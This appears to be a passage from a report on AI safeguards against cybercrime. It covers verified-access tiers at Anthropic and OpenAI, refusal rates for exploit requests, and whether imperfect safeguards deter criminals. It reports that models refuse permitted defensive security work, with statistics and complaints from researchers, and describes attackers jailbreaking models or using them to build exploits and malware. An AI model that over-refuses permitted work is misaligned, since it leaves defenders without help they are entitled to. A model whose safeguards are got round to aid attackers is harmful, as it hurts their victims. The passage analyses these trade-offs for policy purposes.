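Criminals can also divide their work between different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages. If one company's model writes the components and another's debugs them, neither company sees the full pattern unless they share information. OpenAI shared technical details of the Russian-speaking developer's activity with other companies.

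### Checking who is asking

A company can ask security professionals to prove who they are instead of guessing a stranger's purpose. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on October 6, 2026, relaxes the safeguards on some models for people who pass its checks. Ordinary secure programming, such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws, does not require membership.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
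|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools and exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

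Individuals need government-issued photo identification. Organisations that want Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks and show evidence of their security work. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and can show a recent contract, test report or client reference. No tier allows extortion or requests with a stated malicious intent.

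An identity check can't establish what someone will do later. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Bug bounty hunters are among the people Anthropic invites to apply for Defense Access. Handing over a passport would at least make it riskier for such a person to use that access for crime.

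Verified accounts are also worth more to a thief than ordinary ones. Anthropic makes organisations with Defense Access replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will not allow such keys in that tier. Under the seven-day limit, a key like the one an attacker used for three weeks would have stopped working within a week.

OpenAI uses verified access to restrict one especially scarce component. On September 1, 2026, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI uses "Critical" to mean that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, Astra found such flaws in a hardened web browser and turned them into an attack that took control of the computer.

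OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but to limit its most advanced cyber functions at first to "a small group of testers" (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The testers include the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security work, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI would not name the companies. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

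An exploit is a component, so this is a case for refusing a piece. Refusing is more useful when the person asking can't get the help elsewhere, whether he wants one piece or help with a whole program.

### What refusals cost defenders

Many security professionals have been getting frequent refusals from leading AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted partners in a tier called Daybreak Red. The company's aim was to "reduce refusals for certain higher-risk, dual-use cyber tasks", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

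OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of them and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%. The version of Sol that defenders get through Daybreak Blue responded to only 2%, although OpenAI had removed its system-level cyber safeguards, so most of its refusals probably came from the model's own training.

These rates don't measure wrongful refusals, because attackers could make the same requests. The test also covered only advanced work, and models would presumably refuse far fewer requests from a defender who mostly reviews code and sorts alerts. To measure how much refusals hinder defenders, researchers would need a representative sample of defenders' requests and the time lost to each refusal.

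Verified access reduces this drawback but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and said the safeguards might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security.

In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints from security researchers whom Claude had blocked. One of the critics, Tim Becker, argued that real attackers run models on their own machines, and that no sophisticated attacker would waste a zero-day by asking Anthropic's public service to write the exploit. If so, the safeguards would mostly obstruct defenders. But the activist tracked as GTG-50029 used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw, and GTG-20006 used it to rebuild malware. Attackers who run their own models are much harder to count, so Becker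 could still be right about most attackers.

### Do imperfect safeguards help?

Hughes and colleagues are sceptical of most claims about AI and cybercrime, but they found that safeguards "add enough friction and cost" to hinder large-scale criminal use, even where people can get round them fairly easily. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were increasingly hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Jailbreaks became more elaborate in 2026, which also suggests that simple ones had stopped working.

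A safeguard that takes a week to defeat can still matter if criminals have to defeat it again the following week. A criminal running a business needs a tool that works every day, and a beginner may give up after the second failure. Hughes and colleagues do not think safeguards can deter motivated attackers, and recommend combining safeguards with other security measures.

Their evidence is weaker for malware than for AI use in general. If beginners failed mainly because they couldn't repair the code, refusals prevented few additional attacks. The failure of WormGPT and its imitators, which were supposed to have no safeguards, also suggests this, but it doesn't show what beginners could do with a strong model that never refused.

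Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what refusals can achieve. A jailbreak for a downloaded copy keeps working, because the developer can't update it. Forum users have found these models worse than the leading ones, and as long as that remains true, a refusal by a leading company forces a criminal to use a poorer tool. If the gap closes, he will be able to run an equally good model for little more than the price of the hardware.

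Refusals can also deprive AI companies of information. Hughes and colleagues point out that a mainstream chatbot lets police observe what criminals do. If GTG-20006 had been refused every time, it might have moved to its own machines, where no AI company would have seen it. That is a reason to monitor suspicious accounts and share what companies learn from them, but a weak reason to keep helping them, because the group's victims suffer in the meantime.

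### Is evasion a cleaner line?

Far fewer people have an honest reason to get a program past antivirus software than to encrypt a file. Antivirus software also eventually detects each disguise, so a malware author has to keep coming back for help, and each refusal delays him. Both points favour refusing help with evasion rather than with the individual pieces.

But authorised testers need the same help. A company may hire people to attack it with programs that are new to its endpoint detection product, to test whether the product works, and security firms do similar tests on their own products. Ordinary software companies also scramble their code to make it harder to copy. ChatGPT gave the Russian-speaking developer code for disguising programs, so a model will not always be able to identify a request for evasion from the code alone.

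The aim of the work distinguishes malware authors from legitimate developers better than the technique does. A games company that scrambles its code to prevent copying doesn't need to keep changing the program until a particular security product stops detecting it. An ordinary developer whose program sets off a false alarm can report the mistake to the antivirus company. Most people with a good reason to keep testing and changing a program this way are professional testers and security firms, and they can usually prove who they are.

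Verified access is therefore much more practical for evasion than for components, because no company could check every programmer who needs file encryption. In the invented example of 100 people asking for help with evasion, suppose that 60 of the 80 honest ones have verified access. Refusing everyone else would turn away only 20 honest people, at a cost of $1,000. Even if the criminals could easily buy a crypter, the refusals would prevent $2,000 of harm, so they would be worthwhile.

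The 20 would include people with good reasons and no employer to vouch for them. Under Anthropic's rules, an independent researcher can get Defense Access to analyse malware, but only an organisation can get the tier for building attack tools. A student learning to test defences would have to practise without the model's help or use an open-weight model, as a criminal might.
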